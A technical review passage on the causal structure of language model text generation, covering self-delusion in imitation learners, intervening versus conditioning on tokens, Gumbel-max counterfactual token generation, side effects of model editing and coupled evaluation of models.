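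The generating process has the form of a structural causal model (SCM). *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) writes each token as a deterministic function of the text so far, the model, and random noise, Tⱼ = f(T₁, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Uⱼ), where the noise terms U are independent of one another. Forcing token i to be x replaces its equation with Tᵢ = x and leaves the other equations unchanged.

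Suppose we know all the tokens before position i. After the intervention, every later token still comes from its usual equation, so the probability of a particular continuation is

p(tᵢ₊₁ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, x) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, x, tᵢ₊₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Suppose instead that nobody intervened and the model happened to draw x. The conditional probability of the same continuation is the probability of the whole text divided by the probability of the text up to and including x. By the chain rule, the numerator is a product of n factors and the denominator is the product of the first i of them. Those i factors cancel, leaving the product above. So once the prefix is fixed, conditioning on Tᵢ = x and do(Tᵢ = x) give the later tokens the same distribution.

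Setting a token x and observing it give the same distribution over later tokens only if the noise terms are independent. If the program reused one random number for two positions, a drawn x would carry information about the next draw, but a forced x would not. The model must also be able to draw x. A program that samples from the 50 most probable tokens never draws the 51st, so conditioning on it is undefined, but the program can still force it and let the model continue.

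Observing a token can give evidence about earlier tokens that setting it does not. Suppose the first token is A or B with probability 0.5 each, and the second is x with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. The model produces A then x in 45% of runs and B then x in 5%, so someone who sees only that the model drew x should give A a probability of 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9. If the program forces x in every run, x follows A and B equally often, and the probability of A stays at 0.5.

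Setting a token and observing it can lead to different predictions about later tokens when part of the prefix is hidden. Suppose the third token is always y if the first was A, and always z if it was B. A reader who cannot see the first token should expect y with probability 0.9 if the model sampled x as the second token, but 0.5 if someone set that token to x, because the first token is a hidden confounder. Someone who reads a chatbot's reply without seeing its hidden instructions is in the same position.

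The network has the prefix but no record of who wrote each token, unless the text includes one, as chat formats do by marking whose turn it is. The same text therefore gets the same probabilities, whether the network sampled a token or a program set it. This is harmless for predicting the rest of the output, but it causes problems when the token is supposed to be evidence about the world.

### The prize and the frog

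People usually know things they don't write down, and a model that imitates their writing lacks that knowledge. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain the consequences with a game in *Shaking the foundations*. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. A model then learns from records of many games. The records list which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. Half of them read "box 1, prize" and half "box 2, prize".

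A perfect predictor of these records gives each box a probability of 0.5 and, after observing the choice, gives "prize" a probability of 1. Both probabilities are correct as long as the expert is playing.

Now the model takes the expert's place and draws a box from its own predictions, say box 1. The draw depends only on sampling noise, which is unrelated to where the prize is. But the text now reads "box 1", just as it would if the expert had chosen, so the model again predicts a prize with probability 1, even though half the time the box will contain a frog. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, meaning that the model's predictions treat its own action as evidence about the world.

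In the causal graph, the prize's location has an arrow to the expert's choice and another to what the open box contains, so it is a confounder. To predict the contents of box 1, we average over the two locations. The two calculations differ only in the weights:

- Observing the expert open box 1: 1 × P(prize in 1 | box 1) + 0 × P(prize in 2 | box 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1
- Opening box 1 by intervention: 1 × P(prize in 1) + 0 × P(prize in 2) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

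The second line is an example of back-door adjustment, which weights each value of the confounder by its probability before the action. This adjustment requires knowing the graph. If an assistant instead waited for the choice and then put the prize in whichever box the player picked, the records would look the same, but a random choice would win every time, and 1 would be the right answer.

If the records gave the prize's location before the choice, observing the choice and setting it would lead to the same prediction, because the choice could add no information about the location.

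### How a bad guess reinforces itself

With repeated choices, the error can compound. Ortega and colleagues simulated a row of five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator knows all these probabilities but not which machine is best. The researchers ran the imitator three times treating its past choices as evidence and three times treating them as interventions. Each digit below is one choice, and machine 1 is the best.

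| Past choices as evidence | Past choices as interventions |
|---|---|
| 34333 33333 33333 33333 | 14431 11531 11411 11111 |
| 21212 11111 11111 11111 | 54534 53323 11155 11111 |
| 55222 25241 22222 22225 | 21115 45414 51111 14111 |

In two of the three runs on the left, the imitator settled on a bad machine. All three runs on the right ended up mostly on the best one. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic shows why an imitator can settle on a bad machine. The expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if it is the best as if another machine is. A loss on machine 3 is a third as likely if it is the best. An imitator that counts both its own choice of machine 3 and the loss as evidence multiplies the odds of machine 3 against any rival by 6 × ⅓ = 2. Its probability that machine 3 is the best therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.33 after one losing round on that machine.

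That would be a sound inference about a real expert, whose choices contain information. An imitator that treats its own choice as an intervention keeps only the factor of ⅓, and its probability for machine 3 drops to about 0.08.

### The same error in text

In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's own words are actions. Ortega and colleagues consider a text in which the user writes the first word, the model writes the second, and the user writes the third. Let θ stand for whatever a human writer would have known but not written. If a person had written all three words, the right belief about θ would be

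p(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ p(θ) × p(x₁ | θ) × p(x₂ | θ, x₁) × p(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Since the model produced the second word without knowing θ, the factor p(x₂ | θ, x₁) has to go. A network that has only learned to predict human text has no reason to drop it.

Their paper opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it has tacos, and goes back to saying cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. In ordinary text, someone who states what is on a menu has probably read it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a more familiar case. A model that can't identify the author of a research paper outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. Its next predictions then depend on a text in which somebody names Maxwell as the author, and it may go on to produce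 text defending that answer. Neither example is an experiment, and a model could contradict itself or repeat a mistake for other reasons.

The error is small when the rest of the text already determines θ. If the menu is in the prompt, only one hypothesis about the menu has appreciable probability, so multiplying by an extra factor changes almost nothing. Ortega and colleagues expect many practical domains to be like this. The error is large when the prompt contains little information about θ and the model has to guess because it cannot get more.

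### Training on the model's own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. In the prize game, the model predicts which box the expert would open and then draws a box. The expert, who knows where the prize is, reveals the right choice, and training penalizes the model by −log of the probability it gave to that choice. The game then continues from the box that the *model* opened, and the model trains on what was inside. Because its choice doesn't depend on the prize's location, half of those boxes contain frogs, so it learns to predict a prize with probability 0.5. No arrow runs from the location to the choice in these games, so conditioning on the choice gives the same answer as intervening on it. Ortega and colleagues prove the general result for a network flexible enough to fit the probabilities exactly.

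The method needs an expert who knows the hidden facts and can respond to whatever the model does. Recordings cannot replace this expert, because if the model opens box 2 and the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording does not show what would have happened next. The trainer cannot use the ending of another recording that starts with box 2, because in that game the prize was in box 2. Collecting more recordings does not solve this, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem. Conversation is harder still because nobody knows in advance which side will write which word, so the model would have to learn about every token both as an observation and as an intervention. With a vocabulary of two tokens, that raises the number of possible three-token histories from 8 to 64.

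Douglas and colleagues show that a model can also improve without an expert, by retraining on its own actions and their real results. They trained a small transformer on games in which experts open a padlock with 15 switches. The experts know the code, whose last five switches change from game to game, so the model learned to expect success even when it had only guessed which switch to flip. Douglas and colleagues then let it play, labeled the games in which the lock stayed shut as failures, and trained it on those games. Their measure of delusion, the divergence between the predicted and the true probability that the lock opens, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's accuracy in finding the code hardly changed (16.3% before and 17.1% after), as one would expect, since retraining could not give it the code.

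The failure labels are essential. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model trains on its own text from a web corpus, the training only confirms its delusions. A padlock that stays shut shows that the model was wrong, but a web corpus may contain nothing to show that an author was made up.

The hidden variable can also be the kind of player who is acting. In a three-round card game that Douglas and colleagues describe, playing diamonds every time always wins, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, 1/8 win with three diamonds and 1/4 win after starting with a heart. A model that learns from them and then imitates a winner starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. Random players who start with a diamond usually lose, but this model would go on to play diamonds to the end and win, so their losses are no reason for it to avoid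 a first diamond.

### Whether recent models still do it

Developers now train chat models partly on their own outputs, with people or automatic checks scoring the results. If the padlock argument also applies here, this training should reduce self-delusion. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 suggest that many models still have the problem, although models that reason in writing before they answer do better.

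In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a table of five-letter words, each with a number. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not by itself make a later turn count as wrong. Accuracy on turn 100 still fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose.

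Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from next-token training. In training text, a page of wrong sums is evidence of a careless writer, who will probably get the next one wrong too. But the errors here were planted, so they were not evidence of how well the model could add. Larger models also showed the effect. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that a counter which only goes up by one stays accurate where the running total fails, so the difficulty of each step also matters.

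Models that write out their reasoning before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. Reinforcement learning on their own attempts may have trained them not to rely on the history, or the written reasoning may let them redo the sum. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

Seeing its own earlier answer can also make a model more confident, with no new information. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, gave them advice that was sometimes blank, and then let them change their answer. Sometimes the first answer stayed visible, and sometimes "xx" replaced it. Across all types of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see the first one and 32.5% when it could not. When it could see its first answer and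 the advice was blank, it never changed its answer.

Some changes of answer in the hidden condition are due only to random sampling. However, Kumaran and colleagues also computed confidence directly from the scores for each option, and it rose when the answer was visible. They found the bias in GPT-4o and o1-preview too. The bias fits self-delusion, since a model's guess about a latitude is not evidence for that latitude, but a learned habit of sticking to earlier statements would produce much the same results.

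A model would have to recognize its own words before it could discount them. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found signs that models recognize their own words after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They measured entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few next tokens. Each of five chat models had lower entropy when reading its own replies than when reading the other models' replies to the same questions. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion weights and largest at about 70 billion. In one model examined at several stages of training, the effect was absent before post-training and first appeared after training on example replies, only in the assistant's turns.

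A network still computes the same probabilities for identical text, so a model can detect its authorship only from the text itself, for instance because it would have assigned every word a high probability. Self-recognition also does not show that a model discounts its own guesses. Lower entropy means that it continues its own text more confidently, which could make it less likely to correct a wrong guess. G. and Lindsey used models well behind the best available and did not test whether self-recognition changes how a model treats a factual guess.

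### When a user sets a value

A user's prompt can create the same ambiguity. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini to play a shopper and varied the prices of 40 products from zero to twice the normal price. In a real experiment, changing today's price cannot change what the shopper paid last time. But when they asked the model about the last price and about a competitor's price, both answers rose with today's price. The model answered as if it had come across the price in a shop, where a high price suggests that the shop is expensive or that prices have risen generally.

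The simulated demand curve was also wrong. People bought less as the price rose, but the simulated shoppers bought more at first and then less. Gui and Toubia argue that the prompt can be read as two questions with different answers, one about a price a shopper happens to see and one about a price an experimenter sets. Even a better model cannot answer both correctly with the same reply.

They then told the models that the price was random and gave the range. This reduced the error for every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap between simulated and real purchase probabilities fell from 0.532 to 0.397. Part of the gain may have other causes, because the new prompt also asked for an expert's prediction instead of a shopper's decision, and the range revealed the normal price, which was always in the middle. Even with the intervention stated,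 the error is too large for the model to be a reliable substitute for the experiment.

### Supplying the causal graph from outside

In another approach, the researcher supplies a causal graph and a program follows it. The language model provides only probabilities, so the choice between observing and intervening doesn't depend on the model.

Bynum and Cho's gym and marathon experiment worked this way. They call such a combination of a graph and a language model a sequence-driven SCM. To intervene, the program fixes one variable's sentence and generates the others as before, showing GPT-2 only the sentences for each variable's direct causes.

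The effect of do(gym) then depends on the graph. In the sensible graph, the weather is a common cause of the gym and the marathon time, and no arrow connects those two. Setting "to the gym" changes neither the weather nor the marathon time, because that sentence is not in the prompt when GPT-2 generates them. In the absurd graph, the gym is a cause of the weather, so the sentence about the gym is in the prompt when GPT-2 generates the weather, and the intervention can make rain more or less likely. If a user simply typed the sentence about the gym and asked GPT-2 to continue with the weather, the sentence could influence the generated weather in the same way, whether or not going to the gym affects the weather in reality.

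The language model determines how strong each effect is. Bynum and Cho built a larger example with 14 variables about breast cancer patients and asked how the level of a tumor protein, PD-L1, affects the choice of treatment. For one drug combination, GPT-2's probabilities implied no effect on average, while Llama-3-8b's implied that a higher level always makes the combination more likely. The graph was the same, so the disagreement came from the models, and neither answer is evidence about medicine. Bynum and Cho use such simulations to test statistical methods and to examine what a model has absorbed. The simulations are demanding tests because a simple comparison can get the direction of an effect wrong. In one dataset, such a comparison suggested that a higher PD-L1 level lowered the outcome, although the simulation was one in which it raised the outcome. The results also depend on wording,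 so Bynum and Cho wrote ten versions of every sentence.

Im, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Models as Causal Inference Engines*, train the model on data from the system in question instead of relying on what it learned from prose. They write each case as a string in which causes come before their effects, with a special token at the start of each variable, and train an autoregressive model on the strings. They call this conversion "sequencification". To estimate the effect of an action, they draw the confounders from the model, force the action, read off the probability of the outcome, and average over many draws:

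p(y | do(a)) ≈ average of p(y | a, x) over draws of x from p(x)

In the sprinkler example, each string lists the sky, the sprinkler and the ground, in that order. The model draws "cloudy" or "clear" with probability 0.5 each. The program then forces "sprinkler off", after which the model gives wet ground a probability of 0.54 under clouds and 0 under a clear sky. The average is 0.27, the correct interventional answer, while conditioning on "sprinkler off" gives 0.405. Forcing the token doesn't change the earlier draw of the sky, just as it left A at 0.5, and turning off a real sprinkler doesn't change the sky either. Forcing the token matches the real intervention here because the string follows causal order and includes the confounder, the sky.

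Im and colleagues first tested the method in a 4 × 4 maze. Their model received only the starting square and six moves, and it accurately predicted the average distance to the exit for all 4,096 paths. It could also predict the effect of fixing only the first four moves, sampling the last two itself.

A test on real text shows more clearly what each part contributes. Im and colleagues took abstracts of computer science papers and asked how much the word "theorem" raises a paper's chance of acceptance. They simulated the acceptance decisions so they would know the answer, and made fashionable topics such as deep learning a confounder. The table gives the estimated rise in acceptance probability for papers that contain the word.

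| Strength of confounding | True effect | No adjustment | GPT-2, pretrained | GPT-2, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.062 | 0.065 | 0.041 | 0.001 |
| Medium | 0.059 | 0.097 | 0.048 | 0.002 |
| High | 0.028 | 0.160 | 0.025 | 0.001 |

With strong confounding, the unadjusted comparison was nearly six times too high, and the pretrained GPT-2 came close to the true effect. With weak confounding, the unadjusted comparison was more accurate. The same network without pretraining found almost no effect at any level of confounding, which Im and colleagues attribute to its inability to understand text. Pretraining helped the network use the abstracts, but the decision to average over them was based on the graph.

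Im and colleagues list two main limitations. The method can fix or condition on only the first part of a variable, such as the opening moves of a path. It also requires the complete causal graph and data on every variable in it. If the training strings were the prize game's records without the location, the program could not average over that confounder and would predict a prize every time.

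## What the output would have been under another prompt

A tutorial from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) uses the example of a language model that is asked for a fictional employee and writes that Jamie is a 28-year-old man working as a software engineer. Would Jamie still have been a software engineer if the text had said "woman" instead of "man"? Replacing the word and letting the model continue answers a slightly different question. A thousand such runs would show how often the model makes a woman in Jamie's place a software engineer, but not what would have happened in the run that produced the man.

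That run had its own random draws. "Software" may have been so probable that almost any draw would have picked it, or it may have come from an unlikely draw. The question is therefore counterfactual. As in the sprinkler example, answering it means repeating the run with the same noise, and the answer depends on how that noise enters the equations. Researchers disagree about whether one run's noise should carry over to another prompt and, if so, how.

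### Adding noise to the scores

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel and colleagues independently chose the same way of carrying it over, called the Gumbel-max construction. The program adds a separate random number to each token's score, or logit, and picks the token with the largest total:

Tᵢ = the token t with the largest ℓᵢ(t) + Uᵢ(t)

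Here ℓᵢ(t) is the logit of token t given the text so far, and Uᵢ(t) is noise from a Gumbel distribution. A program can generate this noise by drawing a number R between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log R). With this noise, the program chooses each token with exactly its softmax probability, so nobody could tell from the outputs that it samples this way. Log probabilities can replace the logits because the two differ by the same constant for every token.

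Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B a probability of 0.4. The logarithms are −0.51 and −0.92. Adding noise of 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B gives totals of −0.31 and −0.62, so the program outputs A, which has the higher total. If another prompt had made the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the logarithms would have been −0.36 and −1.20. The same noise would have given totals of −0.16 and −0.90, and the output would still have been A.

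Once we know the noise, the changed run has only one possible output. Chatzi and colleagues record the noise by saving the state of the random-number generator at each position, which takes far less memory than saving a number for every token in the vocabulary. Reusing the original random seed would not be enough, because a run that starts from a half-finished text would use the generator's first numbers at a later position.

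Ravfogel and colleagues infer the noise from an existing text. At each position, the token in the text must have had the largest total of logit and noise. Their algorithm draws a plausible value for that total, draws a lower total for every other token, and subtracts the logits to get the noise. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so repeating the procedure can produce several counterfactual texts. If a counterfactual text is longer than the original, the algorithm draws new noise for the extra positions.

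Chatzi and colleagues tried their method on a short fantasy story by Llama 3 8B-Instruct, in which Captain Lyra finds a treasure island and ends up alone and full of regret. They changed the captain's name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model regenerate the rest. With fresh noise, the plot diverged after a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence stayed the same, but then Maeve used the island's wish to bring back her lost love, and the story ended happily.

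We can't safely conclude that the name made the ending happy, because a small change in the probabilities can alter one word, and every later word then depends on a different text. The noise is also assigned by position, so if the new version is one token longer at some point, every later word gets the noise originally applied to the word after it. Still, across 4,000 edited replies from two models, continuations with the original noise were closer to the original text on average than those with fresh noise.

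### Counterfactual stability

In the example with tokens A and B, any noise that produced A before the change also produces A after it, which is a property both groups wanted. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, A wins whenever its noise minus B's noise is greater than log(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. With 0.7 and 0.3, the difference only has to be greater than log(0.3/0.7), or −0.85. A rerun with fresh noise would instead give B 30% of the time.

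If the original output was B, it stays B with probability 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 and otherwise becomes A. Over many original runs, A comes out 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70% of the time, which matches its probability under the new prompt.

Counterfactual stability means that another token can replace the original one only if changing the prompt multiplies the other token's probability by a larger factor than the original token's. If the original token is A, and the new prompt raises A's probability from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers B's from 0.4 to 0.3, the factors are 0.7 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.17 for A and 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 for B, so B cannot replace A.

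Not every correct sampler is stable. A common alternative lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a stretch as long as its probability, and picks the token where a random point lands. Suppose a new prompt changes the probabilities of three tokens as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| New prompt | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If the tokens are ordered A, B, C, then B occupies the stretch from 0.5 to 0.6 under the original prompt, and C covers all of it under the new one. A run that produced B would therefore certainly have produced C, even though B's probability tripled and C's rose by only a quarter. If the tokens are ordered B, A, C, a run that produced B would certainly have produced B again. Ravfogel and colleagues reject this sampler for counterfactuals because its answers depend on an arbitrary ordering of the vocabulary.

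### Side effects of editing a model

Reusing the noise also strictly tests whether an edit to a network is as narrow as its designers intended. If the edit leaves the probabilities unchanged, the network reproduces the original text word for word, so any difference in the text must come from the edit. With fresh noise, even two runs of the unedited network would differ.

Ravfogel and colleagues took the first five words of randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences and let the original model write up to 25 more tokens. They inferred the noise and reran the altered model on it, using 500 sentences for each alteration. They tested three kinds:

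- MEMIT, a method that changes a fact by adjusting a few of the network's weight matrices. They used it to move the Louvre to Rome and koalas to New Zealand in GPT-2 XL.
- Steering, which shifts activations to make a model more truthful or to make its biographies about women instead of men.
- Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of following instructions.

Few of the Wikipedia sentences were related to the alterations, so an ideal edit would have left nearly all of them unchanged. MEMIT came closest, but the texts before and after the edit still differed by 10–15%, measured by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Instruction tuning changed the description of one person from an Egyptian weightlifter to a squash player. Both the original and the tuned model were wrong about another man, an academic, whom the original called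 a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the tuned model called a politician.

The edits also did not reliably change the fact they targeted. Ravfogel and colleagues collected 75 sentences in which the original model placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6% of the counterfactual versions placed it in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. Other details changed too, and in one sentence the museum's founding moved from 1308 to 1108 and a pope became its founder. This could be damage from the edit, or the model could associate Rome with popes.

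The edit distances overstate how much the edits changed the network's probabilities, because one altered word can change all the words after it. They also depend on the choice of Gumbel noise, since a less stable sampler would have produced larger differences from the same edits.

### Why the output probabilities do not settle the answer

Samplers with the same output probabilities can imply different answers about what a particular run would have produced under another prompt. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2026) shows how far these answers can differ, using a very simple language model with two possible prompts, X = 0 and X = 1, and two possible outputs, Y = 0 and Y = 1. The probability of Y = 1 is 0.3 under X = 1 and 0.5 under X = 0. In one run, the prompt was X = 1 and the output was Y = 1. The probability that the output would have been Y = 0 if the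 prompt had been X = 0 depends on the sampler.

In a deterministic model, the noise determines in advance how the output responds to each prompt. There are only four possibilities, and a model assigns a probability to each. The table gives three such models.

| How the output responds | Flipping model | Sticking model | Independent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y equals X | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Y is the opposite of X | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
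| Y is always 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Y is always 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| **Probability that Y would have been 0** | **1** | **0** | **0.5** |

All three have the right output probabilities. Under X = 1, the output is 1 in the rows where Y equals X and where Y is always 1, which add up to 0.3 in every column. Under X = 0, the output is 1 in the rows where Y is the opposite of X and where Y is always 1, which add up to 0.5.

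The run with X = 1 and Y = 1 rules out the two middle possibilities. In the flipping model, only "Y equals X" remains, so the output would certainly have been 0. In the sticking model, only "Y is always 1" remains, so the output would certainly have been 1. If we choose probabilities between these extremes, the probability that the output would have been 1 can take any value from 0 to 1. More runs would not help, because each run shows the output for only one prompt.

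Only the sticking model satisfies counterfactual stability. Switching from X = 1 to X = 0 raises the probability of Y = 1 and lowers that of Y = 0, so an output of 1 has to stay 1. With more than two outputs, stability no longer determines a single answer, so Ravfogel and colleagues need another argument for Gumbel noise. They borrow it from a 1927 theory by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which a person choosing between options gives each a fixed value plus independent noise and takes the highest. If choices among more than two options follow softmax probabilities, the noise in this theory has to be Gumbel noise. They present this mainly as an appeal to precedent, and a theory of human choice is weak evidence about what software would have output.

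### The case for simply rerunning the model

Beckers argues that we don't need to search for the right noise. To find out what a language model might have written under another prompt, we should give it that prompt. On this view, the probability that Y would have been 0 in the example is 0.5, the ordinary probability of that output under X = 0.

His argument relies on nondeterministic causal models. Like an SCM, such a model has a causal graph, but each variable has a probability distribution given its direct causes instead of an equation with a noise term. Chance is a basic part of the model, so there is no hidden noise to infer. An actual run shows only that these causes led to these effects. In a counterfactual, a variable keeps its actual value if its direct causes would have been the same, and otherwise gets a new draw from its distribution given the new causes.

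In the sprinkler example, suppose the day was cloudy, it did not rain, and the sprinkler ran and wet the ground. We ask what would have happened under a clear sky. If the sprinkler would still have run, the ground's direct causes are the same as before, so it stays wet. A language model is different because the whole prompt is among the direct causes of every token it generates. Changing the prompt changes the causes of all of them, so the original output has no bearing on the new one:

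P(output would have been y\* under x\*, given that x produced y) = P(y\* | x\*)

Beckers proves that when only the prompt changes, observing it, setting it, and asking what would have happened under it all lead to the same probabilities, although the three questions still have different meanings. The proof covers any language model that draws each token from its distribution given all the earlier ones. The result is an extreme case of what Bareinboim and colleagues call a collapse of the causal hierarchy.

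The collapse is consistent with the earlier result that data from one level are rarely enough to answer questions at a higher one, because it follows from treating the draws as irreducibly random, which we can't confirm from the outputs. The independent model in the table is deterministic, with a separate noise term for each prompt, and it also gives 0.5.

Real samplers are not irreducibly random, since computers generate their random numbers by calculation. Beckers therefore distinguishes several ways to interpret a language model:

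- On the *literal* reading, the model includes the program that generates the random numbers. With full knowledge of that program, each counterfactual question has one definite answer.
- On the *idealized* reading, the model draws each token at random from its distribution, and the details of the software don't matter.
- The Gumbel approach lies between the two. It includes a sampling mechanism, like the literal reading, but allows researchers to replace the sampler and still call it the same model.

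Beckers argues against the literal reading with the example of a program that takes its random seed from the clock. If the program ran on Tuesday, what it would have written under another prompt that day could differ completely from what it would have written under that same prompt on Wednesday. People who ask what a language model would have written under another prompt don't mean to ask about the day of the week. For the same reason, computer scientists usually interpret programs with random steps in the idealized way.

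His objection to the Gumbel approach is weaker for some software. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the default sampler in PyTorch, a library that many language models run on, uses the Gumbel-max construction. With that sampler, researchers only have to record the noise. But Gumbel noise is then correct on the literal reading because of the sampler, so the answer would change if an engineer switched to a different one.

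The idealized reading also has an odd consequence. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, and outputs 1. If the prompt had contained an extra space that changed none of the probabilities, the model would certainly still have output 1 under Gumbel noise. On Beckers's account, the probability is 1 in 1,000, because any change to the prompt counts as a change in the causes, even if it doesn't affect the probabilities. People who think an irrelevant change should not change the result will want some form of stability.

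In Beckers's framework, a researcher can enforce stability without hidden noise by ruling out the outputs that violate it and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Gumbel noise does more than enforce stability. In one of Beckers's examples, the observed output is impossible under the new prompt, and two other outputs have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Stability rules out neither, so their probabilities should stay the same, but Gumbel noise changes them to 0.35 and 0.65.

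Stability is unhelpful for some purposes. To explain an output, researchers often look for a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different reply. A method that favors the original reply makes such changes harder to find.

### What shared noise is good for

Sharing noise is easier to defend as a way of making comparisons. Suppose two models are exact copies, but the tester doesn't know it. With separate noise, one copy will get some questions right that the other gets wrong, and the tester needs many answers to establish that they are equally good. With the same noise, they give identical answers every time.

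Corvelo Benz and colleagues call this coupled generation and show that it also helps when comparing models that are merely similar. Suppose one model answers a two-choice question correctly with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.6. With separate noise, the difference between their scores has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.49. With shared noise and a stable sampler, the better model is right whenever the worse one is, so their scores differ in only 10% of runs, and the variance is 0.1 − 0.1² = 0.09. The average difference is 0.1 either way, but measuring it to the same precision takes about a fifth as many runs with shared noise.

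The gains in practice were smaller but still large. On multiple-choice questions in college computer science, Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights needed 40% fewer samples to reach the same accuracy. The reduction reached 75% for the most similar models and disappeared for very different ones. The method also requires the models to share a vocabulary, or a way to convert between their vocabularies.

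Shared noise is more controversial when the test counts how often one model's answer beats another's. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two questions, each with one better answer:

| Model | Chance of the better answer, question 1 | Chance of the better answer, question 2 | Average win rate, separate noise | Average win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
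| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.157 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

Model 3 comes first with separate noise, and model 1 comes first with shared noise. The ranking also changed in a real comparison judged by GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B tied for first with a compressed version of itself when the noise was separate, but came first alone when it was shared.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that some apparent advantages in existing rankings may come from the randomness of generation. However, sharing noise changes only which answers appear together, and each model still gives every answer with its usual probability. A person who asks two chatbots a question gets two independent draws, so the win rate with separate noise better describes that person's experience. The rate with shared noise removes differences due to luck, but its value depends on the sampler.

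The same distinction applies to tests for bias. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct generate fictional census records in which the men and women had the same median income. They then changed each person's sex and regenerated the later entries with the original noise. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. Rerunning each record many times with fresh noise would also give the average effect. But the share of men who would have earned less as women depends on how the noise carries over, as the flipping and sticking models show.

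### When the same token means something else

Even a stable sampler can preserve the token a model chose rather than the meaning of the choice. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* gives the example of a text adventure in which a model meets a bear in the woods and can face it (1), hide (2) or run (3). Suppose the model outputs "2", and we want to know what it would have done if it had met a lion in a jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion and options 1 and 3 are cautious. Reusing the token-level noise favors "2" again, so evidence that the model was cautious makes a reckless choice more likely.

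The proposed remedy carries over the meaning of the action instead of the token. A person or another language model first chooses a category that matters, such as cautious or courageous. The method then infers the noise behind the category of the original action, uses that noise to work out the category in the new situation, and picks an action that fits that category. Suppose the model would ordinarily choose options 1, 2 and 3 in the jungle with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the new category is "cautious", the method excludes option 2, and options 1 and 3 get probabilities of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Because the method needs only samples from the model, it works without access to the sampler.

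In one experiment, GPT-2 XL wrote 250 short biographies, and the researchers steered it from male to female subjects while trying to keep each person's profession the same. The most probable profession changed in 4% of cases with the new method and in 40% with token-level noise. In a test with Reddit comments, they changed the last token of the prompt and tried to keep the emotion the same. The figures for the same model were 2% and 32%.

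These results show that the method preserves what it was designed to preserve. They don't show that the people in the biographies would have had the same professions, because no independent record exists of what the model would have written. A researcher who chose to preserve age or tone instead would get different counterfactual biographies from the same original. Averaged over the noise, the method's counterfactuals must match the probabilities that the model gives under the new conditions, and the paper proves that they do. Gumbel noise, the line-based sampler and a simple rerun also meet this requirement, so no collection of outputs can show which of them is right.

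### A causal model of the generating process

This work supports the claim that the generating process is causal. Everyone in the debate accepts the same causal graph and the same probabilities after an intervention. They disagree only about what a single run would have output under another prompt. The generating process is therefore a fully specified causal model for the first two of Pearl's levels, association and intervention. The third level, counterfactuals, requires deciding what counts as part of the model.

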